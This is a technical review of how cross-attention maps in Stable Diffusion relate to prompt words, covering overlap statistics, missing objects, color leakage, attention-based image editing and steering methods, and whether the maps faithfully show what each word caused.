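Unrelated words have an mIoU of 47.5%, which is higher than the average for grammatical pairs and far more than chance would produce. If two regions each covered 30% of the image and their positions were independent, they would share 9% of the image and together cover 51%, for an IoU of about 18%. One likely reason for the high overlap is that many images have one main subject, and most words' maps concentrate on it. Another is that the start token takes less of the attention weight in some places than in others, which would brighten all the other tokens' maps in those places.

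An mIoU of around 50% is poor evidence that the model has connected two words, because adjectives and their nouns score 51.1%, only 3.6 points above unrelated words. Determiners and prepositions overlap less with their nouns than unrelated words do with each other, and since they are very common in captions, they pull down the average for grammatical pairs.

Verbs have larger regions than their subjects and objects. Judging by the two shares, an object's region is about 60% as large as its verb's. Tang and colleagues suggest that a verb provides context for both its subject and its object, so its map includes their surroundings. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the later finding that maps for verbs like "hold" and "kiss" cluster around points of contact. However, the researchers who made those maps used newer generators and didn't compare region sizes.

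The imbalance seems to depend more on the type of word than on its place in the sentence. The verb has the larger region even when the noun governs it, as "man" governs "riding" in "a man riding a horse". The verb also has the larger region whether it follows the noun, as in "dogs chase", or precedes it, as in "chase a ball".

Tang and colleagues point out that when "of" joins two nouns, the governing word is often a collective noun, as in "pile of oranges", where the pile naturally includes the oranges. They find it more surprising that the region for the adjective "rusty" is typically larger than the region for "shovel", because they expected an object to contain its attributes.

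### Pronouns

The maps of two words for the same thing overlap more than those of any other pair. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of coreference resolution, which means working out what a word such as "his" refers to. In the earlier revision, they concluded only that both words attend to the same thing. That weaker claim is safer, because the maps could overlap without the model having resolved what "his" refers to. In a caption such as "a man walking his dog", there is only one plausible owner, and CLIP's one-way mask lets the vector for "his" include information about "man".

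A harder test uses a pronoun that could refer to either of two nouns. For *Picturing Ambiguity*, Park, Janecek and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 500 prompts such as "The ant could not carry the leaf because it was too weak", and checked them by hand. They kept the brightest 10% of each map, so every region had the same size and no word could dominate. They counted the pronoun and a noun as linked if their regions had an IoU above 0.4.

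They excluded images that contained written text, which can attract the maps, and images in which the two nouns' own regions overlapped by more than 0.4. That left 269 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. The pronoun matched the right noun in 55 of them, the wrong noun in 42, and neither in 172. The match was therefore right in 56.7% of 97 cases, which isn't clearly better than chance in a sample that small. SDXL produced only one match in 425 images, because the pronoun's map was usually spread across the whole picture.

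CLIP's mask makes it almost impossible for the text encoder alone to pass this test. The deciding word comes after "it", so the vector for "it" would be the same if the ant sentence ended with "too heavy", which would make "it" the leaf. The deciding word can affect the pronoun's map only indirectly, for instance by changing how the ant looks. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about captions in which the earlier words already settle the question. But it shows that high overlap in such captions isn't evidence of common-sense reasoning about pronouns.

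### Two nouns of the same kind

The maps of nouns joined by "and", as in "a cat and a dog", have an mIoU of 38.2%. This is lower than most but far from zero, even though the nouns name separate objects. Tang and colleagues suspected that the overlap came partly from the nouns' similar meanings. They also expected prompts with two similar nouns to fail more often by producing only one of the objects.

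To test this, they used WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning, to sort COCO's objects into kinds such as wild animals, fruit and cutlery. They then generated 1,000 images from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". About half the prompts named two objects of the same kind, and the rest named objects of different kinds, as in "a cake and a bus".

Three people looked at each image and chose the objects they saw from a list. The two objects chosen most often became the image's label, and the image counted as correct if these were the two in the prompt. This rule is lenient, because if all three people chose "giraffe" and only one chose "zebra", the image could still count as showing both.

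| | Same kind | Different kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images with both objects | 52% | 61% |
| mIoU of the two nouns' regions | 46.7% | 22.9% |
| Images with both objects when the IoU was 0.4 or less | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Images with both objects when the IoU was 0.4 to 0.6 | 19.3% | 56.1% |
| Images with both objects when the IoU was 0.6 or more | 9.8% | 36.0% |

Both predictions held. Prompts with two nouns of the same kind failed more often, and their maps overlapped about twice as much. But an mIoU of 46.7% is about the same as for unrelated words in captions. The unusual figure is the low overlap between nouns of different kinds. (The comparison is rough because these prompts are much shorter than captions.)

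Failure is also more closely linked to overlap than to the kind of object. Prompts with similar nouns did almost as well as the others when the regions overlapped little, but fewer than one in ten of their images contained both objects when the regions overlapped heavily.

*MIFO* (2025) describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. Words with related meanings have similar keys, so an image location whose query matches "giraffe" will also tend to match "zebra". Softmax then divides the weight between the two words, and the location receives a mixture of their value vectors. If both words had the same score, the mixture would contain equal parts of each vector and be poorly suited to generating either animal.

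### Does overlap cause objects to go missing?

The figures also fit the opposite explanation, that the failure to draw an object causes the overlap. Suppose Stable Diffusion draws a giraffe and no zebra. The relative threshold still gives "zebra" a region. The giraffe is probably the most zebra-like thing in the picture, so the region falls on it, and the two maps overlap heavily.

This would also explain why similar nouns overlap more in failed images. "Fridge" should match a giraffe less well than "zebra" does. In Tang and colleagues' images, the mIoU ranged from 5.4% for correct images of different kinds of object to 60.9% for failed images of similar objects. According to *Obtaining Favorable Layouts for Multiple Object Generation* (2024), Stable Diffusion 2.1 fails mainly by leaving subjects out and less often by blending them, so many failed images probably contain just one object for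 both words to match.

A DAAM map can't settle the question because it adds up all the denoising steps. Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, followed the maps step by step in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one example with a cat and a vase, they compared a successful image with one missing the cat. The overlap was considerably higher in the failed image during most of the process, so it didn't appear only once the picture was finished.

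They then tested three possible causes on 190 prompts, which paired 20 objects in every combination:

- too little attention to an object's word
- attention spread too widely around the center of the word's map
- too much overlap between the two words' maps

All three were correlated with missing objects, as judged by a model that answers questions about images, but the measures of overlap had the strongest correlations. These measures don't use a threshold. One of them scales each map so that its values P add up to 1, and then finds its center of mass:

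c = Σ P(i, j) · (i, j)

The center of a word's map is the average position in the map, weighted by brightness. The squared distance between two words' centers measures how far apart their maps are, even if neither map has a sharp edge.

Marioriyad and colleagues also found that pushing the maps apart during generation made more objects appear, raising the score from human judges by 23 points. This result is better evidence than a correlation that overlap plays a causal role, and it is hard to explain if overlap is only a by-product of failure. *AI-T2I* (2026) is a more recent method that separates words' maps.

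Calling overlap the root cause, as Marioriyad and colleagues do, is still too strong. They push the maps apart by changing the latent, which also alters the image features. High overlap in the early maps doesn't show that overlap came first either, because maps take shape early and only one object could already have been forming. The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Some starting noise favors a single object, both words' maps concentrate on it, and the competition between the words then makes it harder for a second object to form.

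Objects can also interfere with each other through self-attention, which word maps don't show. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) reports how strongly each subject responded to the other subjects and to the background, averaged over image patches. With two subjects, the response was 0.117 to the other subject and 0.104 to the background. With three, the figures were 0.136 and 0.100. Similar characters can therefore blend into one even if the maps for their words are well separated.

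### Adjectives that change the background

If the map for "rusty" extends beyond the shovel, the word might also affect the shovel's surroundings. Tang and colleagues call this entanglement, and they looked for it by changing only the adjective in a prompt. A new adjective would normally change the layout too, so they reused all the cross-attention maps from the original prompt, a technique from *Prompt-to-Prompt*. If the adjective affected only the object it describes, the background would then stay the same.

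They tried three prompts:

- For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" was broad and the shed didn't look clean. When they changed the adjective to "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned gray or wooden as well.
- For a ball rolling down a hill, "bumpy" gave rugged ground, "smooth" gave flatter ground, and "spiky" gave blades of grass.
- For a car driving down the streets, changing its color between blue, green and red also tinted the background.

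Tang and colleagues suggest measuring the tint in the car images, for example as the amount of extra green outside the car, but they show only cropped backgrounds with the colors exaggerated. The evidence for adjectives is therefore three chosen prompts with three adjectives each, which is enough to show that entanglement happens but not how often.

Because the experiment kept the maps fixed, "metallic" was given the broad map from "rusty", and its content went to the shed whether or not its own map would have extended that far. The experiment is therefore good evidence that content follows an imposed map, but weaker evidence that "metallic" normally spreads to the background.

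The adjective may also affect the background through other words. In the shovel prompt, "rusty" comes before "shed", so the vector for "shed" can include information about "rusty". Attention to "shed" could then make the shed rusty, even if the map for "rusty" stayed on the shovel. The end token and padding tokens can carry the same information. Comparing the prompt with one that puts the shed first, such as "a clean shed with a rusty shovel", would help separate these explanations.

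Some of this may not be a fault. As Tang and colleagues point out, a rusty shovel probably belongs in a rusty place, and photographs of rusty tools presumably often show one. But the prompt asked for a clean shed, so the model followed the usual association instead of the instruction.

### A purple carrot

A color adjective can also move its noun's map to a different object. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 2 an image of a carrot and an eggplant. The DAAM-style map for "carrot" fell on the carrot when the prompt included "an orange carrot", but moved to the eggplant when the prompt included "a purple carrot".

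This is likely because the vector for "carrot" includes information about "purple", the word before it, so its key may match purple parts of the image. In a phrase like this, the noun's map reflects the noun as modified by the adjective. This also makes the overlap figures for adjectives and nouns harder to interpret, since some of the overlap may come from the adjective's influence on the noun's vector.

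Fathi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to classify existing images, not to create new ones. They added noise to an image, measured how well the model predicted that noise with different prompts, and chose the prompt with the smallest error. Their prompts also said "and another object" instead of naming the eggplant. If a prompt had included "eggplant", that word would have competed with "carrot" for the same area, so the shift might have been smaller.

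They repeated the test with images in which objects had unnatural colors. The color in the prompt still guided the noun's map in nearly the same way, but the classifier's answers changed a lot:

| Images | Chose the right color | Chose the other object's color |
| --- | --- | --- |
| natural colors | 21.2% | 64.0% |
| unnatural colors | 61.5% | 33.9% |

With natural colors, the model often preferred the wrong prompt. Fathi and colleagues suggest that the word "carrot" already accounts for orange, so a prompt that mentions purple helps explain the rest of the image. This shortcut stops working when the carrot isn't orange. The attention maps behaved the same in both cases, so they don't explain why the answers differed. A noun's map can be in the wrong place whether or not the model reaches the right answer.

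In an example closer to ordinary image generation, Fathi and colleagues let the model fully redraw a picture of a table and a round clock with the prompt "a square table and another object". Squarish shapes appeared on the clock, while the table changed relatively little. Without the word "square", the clock stayed as it was. So an attribute can move to the wrong object in the image as well as in the map, although this evidence comes from a single scene.

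### The same words in a different order

Overlap can show that two words share a region, but not how the things they name are related. For example, the maps for "tree" and "cart" might well overlap for both "a tree in a cart" and "a cart in a tree". A model has to distinguish these captions to draw or recognize the right scene.

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test for this ability. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. A model gives every combination of image and caption a score for how well they match. Three results follow from these scores:

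- The text score is the share of items in which the model prefers the right caption for both images.
- The image score is the share in which it prefers the right image for both captions.
- The group score is the share in which it gets all of these comparisons right.

If the pairings were scored at random, the text and image scores would each be 25%, because each requires two independent comparisons to come out right. The group score would be 16.7%, because both correct pairings must score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens in four of the 24 possible orders of four numbers.

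In *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor*, Agarwal, Gwilliam and colleagues (2025) used the cross-attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2.1 for the test. For each image and caption, they added noise to the image at five levels and ran the model with the caption. They summed the maps over layers and noise levels, then reduced them to one number with a formula that weights the highest values most heavily. They averaged the results over three trials.

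| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 attention maps | 31.9% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H | 30.7% | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

OpenCLIP ViT-H includes the text encoder that Stable Diffusion 2 uses. The attention maps do slightly better than the full OpenCLIP model, but with 400 items, differences of one or two points mean little. The text score is somewhat above chance, so the maps seem to contain some information about word order. If the model chose captions for the two images independently, it would reach this score by choosing correctly about 56% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

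The image and group scores are below chance, perhaps more because of how the maps are converted into a score than because of word order. Suppose one image has a large, clear tree and cart and the other has small ones. The first might get more concentrated attention with either caption, so it would score higher both times and the model would fail the item. The text score avoids this problem because it only compares captions for the same image, but it still provides no evidence that the maps reliably show who is doing what to whom.

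Other models now do much better on Winoground. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports a score of 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 85.5% for people. GPT-4.1 reached 91.38% when the method matched both captions to both images together, instead of requiring each comparison to be right. Joint matching would also make the test easier for attention maps, since an image that scores highly with every caption would no longer cause a failure. Agarwal and colleagues don't report such a score, so it is unclear how much of the maps' poor result comes from the scoring and how much from Stable Diffusion's poor handling of word order.

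## What happens to the image when the maps are changed?

We can't tell from a finished map whether it shaped the image or merely followed it. One way to find out is to intervene while the image is forming. A cross-attention layer outputs AV, the attention weights (the maps) times the value vectors, so researchers can change either the maps or the values and keep the other fixed. They have done both, usually to edit or improve images. When they kept the maps and changed the words, the layout mostly stayed the same and the content changed. Experiments that change the maps instead are harder to interpret because most do so only indirectly.

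### Old maps with new words

Editing images through their cross-attention maps goes back to *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). Changing only "lemon" to "pumpkin" in a prompt for a lemon cake would usually change the image's layout too. To preserve the layout, *Prompt-to-Prompt* runs both prompts side by side from the same noise. At each denoising step, it copies the cross-attention maps from the first run into the second, which multiplies them by the value vectors of its own prompt.

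With the copied maps, the pumpkin cake kept the shape and position of the lemon cake, and the lemons in the top left corner turned into pumpkins. The prompt "pasta cake" produced layers of pasta with tomato sauce in the same arrangement. Without the copied maps, the same noise produced cakes with a structure unrelated to the lemon cake's.

The layer uses keys only to compute the maps, so the new prompt's keys have no effect in steps where the maps are copied. In those steps, "pumpkin" can affect the image through cross-attention only by way of the value vectors. This is good evidence that the values supply much of the content and the maps supply much of the layout. But the evidence consists of chosen examples rather than measurements, and the examples come from Google's Imagen, not Stable Diffusion.

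When the user replaces a word, the method usually copies the maps only in the early steps:

maps used at step t = M*ₜ if t < τ, and Mₜ otherwise

Mₜ stands for the original prompt's maps and M*ₜ for the new prompt's. The step number t counts down as the noise disappears, so the original maps apply until t falls below τ. This cut-off is necessary because copied maps also constrain an object's shape. In one example, the new prompt replaced "bicycle" with "car", but the model still drew a bicycle when the maps were copied at every step. The value vectors for "car" weren't enough to produce a car in a layout made for a bicycle.

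When the user adds words, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river", the method copies maps only for the words that both prompts share:

weight of token j at location i = M*ᵢⱼ if j is new, and Mᵢₖ if j matches token k of the original prompt

Adding "crushed" to a prompt about a car damaged the car but preserved the street around it. The method can also copy a single word's map. Copying only the map for "butterfly" kept the butterfly and let the rest of the scene change.

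A third kind of edit multiplies one word's map by a number c between −2 and 2. This makes a ball more or less fluffy, or changes the amount of snow on a "snowy mountain". It looks like direct evidence that a stronger map has a stronger effect, but it can't separate the map from the value vector. If a word has weight a at some location and value vector v, then

(c · a) · v = a · (c · v)

Doubling the map therefore has exactly the same effect on the layer's output as doubling the length of the value vector.

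### Self-attention can also hold the layout

Self-attention maps, which link image locations to one another, can also preserve a layout. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, repeated this kind of editing with Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they copied the changed word's cross-attention map in every layer, a dog didn't fully turn into a rabbit and a black car didn't turn coral. They got better results by leaving cross-attention alone and copying the self-attention maps. Copying these in layers 4 to 14 preserved the structure and still allowed the edit, while copying them in all layers preserved so much of the structure that the edit failed.

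Liu and colleagues blame the failed edits on information about the old word in its cross-attention map. To test this, they trained small classifiers to predict an animal or a color from a map, with ten options each, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table averages their results for the five animals and five colors they list.

| Map given to the classifier | Animals | Colors |
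| --- | --- | --- |
| the animal or color word's own map | 95% | 84% |
| self-attention map | 50% | 10% |
| map for "car", after a color word | not tested | 43% |
| map for "a", before the color word | not tested | 10% |

The last two rows fit CLIP's one-way mask, since "car" comes after the color word and "a" comes before it.

The classifiers show that maps for different words look different, but not that a map carries the color black into the image, since a map only sets how much each value vector contributes at each location. A copied map could still ruin an edit by giving "coral" too little weight or by forcing a dog's outline onto a rabbit, which seems a simpler explanation for the failures.

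### The same maps with cleaner values

If the values carry the content, changing them should correct a misplaced color without changing the maps. Feng, He and colleagues (2022) tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*. They were trying to address color leakage, in which one object's color appears on another, and suspected that CLIP's one-way mask caused it.

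Their method, Structured Diffusion Guidance, uses a parser to find the noun phrases in a prompt and encodes each phrase separately. It then puts each phrase's new vectors back into the full prompt, which gives one altered copy of the prompt per phrase. The maps M still come from the original prompt, and the layer averages the outputs for the original and the k copies:

O = (M·V₀ + M·V₁ + … + M·Vₖ) / (k + 1)

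V₀ contains the original value vectors and V₁ to Vₖ those of the copies.

When Stable Diffusion was given a prompt describing "a long narrow yellow kitchen" and "black and white floor tiles", yellow leaked into the floor. The new values stopped this, even though the map for "yellow" still slightly highlighted the floor. Feng and colleagues therefore concluded that "inaccurate attention distributions contribute little to the final image content".

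That is a strong conclusion to draw from one kitchen example, and another of their examples suggests the opposite. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the map for "bird" also lit up around the bear's mouth, and the bear had something like a beak. They attribute the beak to the inaccurate map. Perhaps a stray map does little harm unless it is strong, but they didn't vary the strength to test this.

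The intervention also only partly separates the phrases. With two phrases, the layer averages three versions of the value vector for "tiles". Only one comes from encoding "black and white floor tiles" separately, and the other two can still contain information about "yellow". This may explain why the images often look almost the same as ordinary ones, a similarity that both Feng and colleagues and *Attend-and-Excite* point out. After discarding the most similar fifth of image pairs, Feng and colleagues asked people which image matched the prompt better. On captions with at least two colors, people preferred the new method in 42.2% of cases and Stable Diffusion in 35.6%.

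### Steering the maps as the image forms

Other methods leave the text vectors alone and steer the maps toward a desired shape. They don't edit the maps directly. At each step, they run the network, calculate how far the maps are from the goal (the loss L), and change the latent x slightly in the direction that reduces it:

x′ = x − α∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent, and α sets the size of the change.

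*Attend-and-Excite* introduced this approach for objects that go missing. It sets aside the start token, recomputes the weights among the remaining tokens, and smooths each noun's map so that a single bright cell doesn't count as an object. The loss is

L = max over nouns s of (1 − max Aₛ)

where Aₛ is the map for noun s. Each update therefore brightens the peak of whichever noun has the weakest one. In a survey of 65 people, 91% of responses for pairs of animals preferred its images over those of three alternatives, including plain Stable Diffusion, which got 2%.

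A bright spot for each noun doesn't ensure that the adjectives end up on the right objects. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, addressed this with a method called SynGen. It uses spaCy's parser to find each noun that names an object, along with its modifiers. In "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", the pairs are "pink" with "sunflower" and "yellow" with "flamingo". The loss has one part that pulls the maps of each pair together and another that pushes them away from the maps of all other words:

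L = L₊ + L₋

L₊ = Σᵢ Σ₍ₘ,ₙ₎ dist(Aₘ, Aₙ)

L₋ = −Σᵢ (1/|Uᵢ|) Σ₍ₘ,ₙ₎ Σᵤ ½ [dist(Aₘ, Aᵤ) + dist(Aᵤ, Aₙ)]

The index i runs over the groups of a noun and its modifiers, and (m, n) over the pairs of modifier and noun in a group. Uᵢ is the set of words outside the group, |Uᵢ| is their number, and u is one of them. The distance between two maps is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

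dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A log(A/B) + ½ Σ B log(B/A)

The sums run over image locations, after each map is scaled to add up to 1. Suppose an image has two locations, and the scaled maps are (0.8, 0.2) for "pink", (0.6, 0.4) for "sunflower" and (0.1, 0.9) for "flamingo". The distance from "pink" is about 0.10 to "sunflower" and 1.25 to "flamingo". The loss is lower when the first distance is small and the second is large, as they are here.

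SynGen intervenes in the first 25 of 50 denoising steps. With fewer steps, colors still leaked, and with more, the images became blurred.

Rassin and colleagues had people check where each attribute appeared. They used 177 simple prompts of the kind in *Attend-and-Excite* and 200 harder ones, which might pair "a blue furry spotted bird" with another object. An attribute that appears on both the right object and a wrong one can count in both of the first two measures. All figures are percentages.

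| Method | On right object, simple | On right object, hard | On wrong object, simple | On wrong object, hard | Objects missing, simple | Objects missing, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.1 | 47.8 | 68.6 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 26.2 |
| Structured Diffusion Guidance | 55.7 | 48.7 | 67.6 | 30.6 | 21.1 | 28.5 |
| *Attend-and-Excite* | 81.9 | 52.5 | 63.8 | 31.6 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
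| SynGen | 94.8 | 74.9 | 23.8 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 16.3 |

*Attend-and-Excite* makes most missing objects appear but hardly reduces leakage. SynGen cuts leakage by about two thirds on the simple prompts. In a separate comparison, people chose SynGen's images as the best match for 38% of the simple prompts and 25% of the hard ones, compared with 18% and 13% for the runner-up, *Attend-and-Excite*. Most of the remaining prompts had no majority winner.

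SynGen never changes the value vectors, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that inaccurate attention barely matters. But changing the latent also changes the image features, and with them the queries and self-attention, which could explain part of the improvement.

The improvement doesn't come mainly from aligning adjectives' maps with their nouns' maps. Rassin and colleagues compared four versions of the images for 100 hard prompts. The full loss, which pulls the maps of adjectives and their nouns together and also pushes maps apart, won for 27 prompts, and unmodified Stable Diffusion won for four. Pushing alone won for three, and pulling alone won for none. The other 66 prompts had no majority winner. Pulling without pushing also left more objects missing, so an adjective's map can overlap its noun's map even when the picture is wrong.

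### Gathering and separating

*AI-T2I* (May 2026) adds a goal that SynGen doesn't have. A word's map can have several bright areas, which may put a rabbit's ears on a bird's body. The method finds these areas and pulls their centers together, for both nouns and adjectives. To keep two nouns apart, it uses

L = 1 − d/d_max

where d is the distance between the centers of mass of their maps and d_max is the diagonal of the map. It also retains the loss from *Attend-and-Excite* in a simplified form.

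The images are scored by having another model caption each one and using CLIP to measure how similar the caption is to the prompt. For pairs of animals, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.767 and *Attend-and-Excite* 0.806. Gathering each noun's map without separating the two maps gave 0.804, separating them without gathering gave 0.833, and doing both gave 0.834. So nearly all of the gain over *Attend-and-Excite* came from separating the maps. For pairs of colored objects, gathering the adjectives' maps raised the score slightly, from 0.828 to 0.838.

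The method isn't clearly the best of its kind. *Unlocking the Potential of Text-to-Image Diffusion with PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that also pushes the maps of nouns and adjectives away from those of articles. That method scored 0.844 for pairs of colored objects but only 0.823 for pairs of animals. Steering also helps less when the generator already follows prompts well. With the newer model Qwen-Image, *AI-T2I* raised the score for colored objects only from 0.895 to 0.897.

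### Confining an adjective to its noun

CLIP scores are a poor test of whether colors are on the right objects. Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave CLIP real photographs with two descriptions each, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct description only 63% of the time. EPViT, a model they trained to recognize the attributes of particular objects, reached 91%. So the CLIP scores for *AI-T2I* are better evidence that objects appear than that they have the right colors.

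Trusca and colleagues tested the role of an adjective's map more directly. Their method, focused cross-attention, generates the image twice from the same noise. The first run records where each noun's map is bright. The second run lets an adjective receive weight only in its noun's region by setting its score everywhere else to minus infinity. They also tried another text encoding, DisCLIP, which adds separately encoded phrases to the prompt.

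The table shows how often EPViT matched an image to its real prompt rather than the version with swapped attributes, so 50% is chance. Leakage is the share of objects that human judges found at least partly in the other object's color. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Mixed attributes | Colors only | Leakage, colors only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion | 59.1 | 61.1 | 64.9 |
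| with focused cross-attention | 60.4 | 62.1 | not reported |
| with DisCLIP | 61.4 | 62.8 | not reported |
| with both | 63.5 | 66.3 | 56.8 |
| Structured Diffusion Guidance | 62.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 |
| *Attend-and-Excite* | 73.4 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| SynGen | 80.3 | 87.8 | 32.1 |

SynGen again performs best, and *Attend-and-Excite* again barely changes leakage. The second row matters most for interpreting a DAAM map, because confining the adjective's map raised the scores by only about one point. It should have helped much more if colors leaked mainly because that map spread too far.

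One likely reason is that the value vectors of later words also contain the adjective's content, and the mask doesn't change those vectors. Another possible reason is that Stable Diffusion drew both objects in the right colors in only 21% of the images. When one object is missing, both nouns' maps may cover the other object, leaving no separate regions for the mask to enforce.

The same mask worked better in DeepFloyd IF, a generator with a T5 text encoder, raising the color score from 64.4% to 70.4%. An adjective's map may therefore matter in some models, even though the mask had only a weak effect in Stable Diffusion.

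These experiments suggest that the cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion help determine where things appear, together with self-attention and the starting noise. The value vectors carry much of the information about what appears there.

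## Does a word's map show what the word caused?

A word's map only partly shows what the word caused. It shows where the U-Net gave weight to that word's own vector, but the word can also affect the image through other tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1, much of the prompt's influence comes through the end token and the padding tokens, whose maps DAAM's users never see. DAAM also counts the maps from the last denoising steps in full, even though the prompt barely affects the image in those steps.

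An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused a model's output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. The human ratings and the comparisons with outlines suggest that DAAM's maps are plausible for many words, but not that they are faithful.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Tang and colleagues chose attention weights mainly because they take little compute to collect and are easy to combine, but there is also reason to expect them to reflect influence. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) explains that, in models that reason about pictures, a weight controls how much of an input gets into the layer's output. Removing an input with a large weight should therefore tend to have a large effect.

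Tang and colleagues also quote the best-known doubt about this, from Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). Serrano and Smith studied models that classify texts, for example by a question's topic or a review's rating. They set some of a model's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 again, and checked whether the classification changed.

The item with the highest weight usually mattered more than a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification. Serrano and Smith then removed items one by one until it did change. Removing them in order of weight often took fewer removals than a random order. Ordering them by gradient, meaning how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight, often took even fewer. In ten of 16 models, the gradient order took fewer removals than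 the weight order for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

This test was lenient because it only measured which of the vectors entering the attention layer mattered. Those vectors already contained information from neighboring words, as they do in Stable Diffusion. The result doesn't apply directly to image generation, though, because a text classifier gives one answer per text and an image has thousands of locations.

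Tang and colleagues reply that gradients are intractable for diffusion models, which is true of a full map for every pixel. But Serrano and Smith needed only one gradient per decision. Someone could similarly choose one region of an image and compute how its predicted noise depends on each token's weights, which takes a handful of backward passes per step. Methods such as *Attend-and-Excite* already run backward passes through the U-Net while generating an image. Even if there were no practical alternative, that wouldn't make attention maps faithful.

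### What a weight leaves out

Suppose a token has weight a and value vector v at some location, and u is the weighted average of all the other tokens' value vectors. The layer's output there is

o = a·v + (1 − a)·u

If we remove the token and rescale the other weights, the output becomes u, so it changes by

o − u = a·(v − u)

The effect of removing a token depends on its attention weight and on how much its value vector differs from the average of the other tokens' value vectors. If the two are equal, removing the token changes nothing, however large its weight. DAAM's map contains only the weights, so it doesn't show this difference.

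*ETC* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, does a similar calculation without rescaling and gets a change of a·v. It uses this result to defend attention as a practical proxy, but warns that the result doesn't establish exact causal attribution. In a real network, removing a token changes the features from which later layers compute their attention weights.

The start token is the clearest example of a token that gets attention weight without carrying content from the prompt. It takes over 0.9 of the weight, but its vector is the same for every prompt. When Yi and colleagues filled all 77 positions with start tokens, the images contained nothing from the prompt. When they used one start token and 76 of the prompt's end tokens, the images showed the prompt's content again. They think the start token mainly regulates how much weight is left for the other tokens. The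 image still depends on it. Yu and colleagues found that masking the start token changed the whole image, while masking any single word left the overall content in place.

Looking at one map at a time can also hide influence that many tokens share. If "dog" has a weight of 0.03 at some location and each of 60 padding tokens has a weight of 0.001, each padding token's map is thirty times fainter there than the map for "dog", but together the padding tokens have twice its weight. If their value vectors also contain information about the dog, they may contribute more of it than the word does.

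### Swapping the end tokens

Stable Diffusion 1 fills the unused positions after a prompt with copies of the end token. Yi and colleagues therefore group the original end token and its copies together as "end tokens", and they tested how much these matter in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used 3,000 pairs of prompts, of which 2,000 had the form "a blue bird" and the rest were more complex. After encoding both prompts in a pair, they swapped the end tokens' vectors, so that each image came from the words of one prompt and the end tokens of the other.

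Three automatic scores measured how well the images matched each prompt: CLIP similarity between image and text; BLIP-VQA, in which a model answers questions such as "a blue bird?"; and MiniGPT-4, in which a model describes the image and then rates the match. Yi and colleagues also repeated the exchange for the keys only and for the values only. In each cell, the first number is the match with the prompt the words came from, and the second is the match with the prompt the end tokens came from.

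| What they exchanged | CLIP | BLIP-VQA | MiniGPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| keys and values | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| values only | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| keys only | 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.62 |

After the full exchange, all three scores favor the end tokens' prompt, but the images don't match that prompt well either. It scores 0.44 on BLIP-VQA, about half the 0.90 for unaltered prompts from the same collection. The words still contribute something, since their prompt scores 0.33. The last row suggests that an image following one prompt scores only about 0.24 on the other.

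The last two rows matter most for DAAM. Exchanging the end tokens' keys hardly changed the attention weights, presumably because the start token gets most of the weight anyway, and the images still matched the prompt that supplied the words. Exchanging the end tokens' values moved the images much further from that prompt, but values affect the maps only indirectly, by changing the image features used to compute later queries.

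The size of the effect depends on prompt length. "A blue bird" has three word tokens and 73 end tokens. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words to fill more of the 77 positions, the images moved back towards the prompt the words came from. The first few end tokens also had more influence than the later ones. A typical photo caption is longer than this example, so its words probably have more influence than these figures suggest.

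### Colors survive and nouns lose out

In the swapped prompts, some words affected the image more than others. When the words were "a brown chair" and the end tokens came from "a blue bird", the image showed a brown bird. Yi and colleagues' explanation is that the end tokens quickly settle the overall shape, and the words' maps then take on that shape. The word "brown" can still change the bird's color, but "chair" would require a different shape.

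In another example, the word "chair" failed to produce a chair, but its map clearly outlined the object that the end tokens had produced. An adjective's map can look much the same when its color or texture does appear, so the maps don't show this difference between parts of speech.

The evidence for the difference consists of example images. Yi and colleagues don't report separate scores for colors and nouns, although BLIP-VQA uses separate questions about them.

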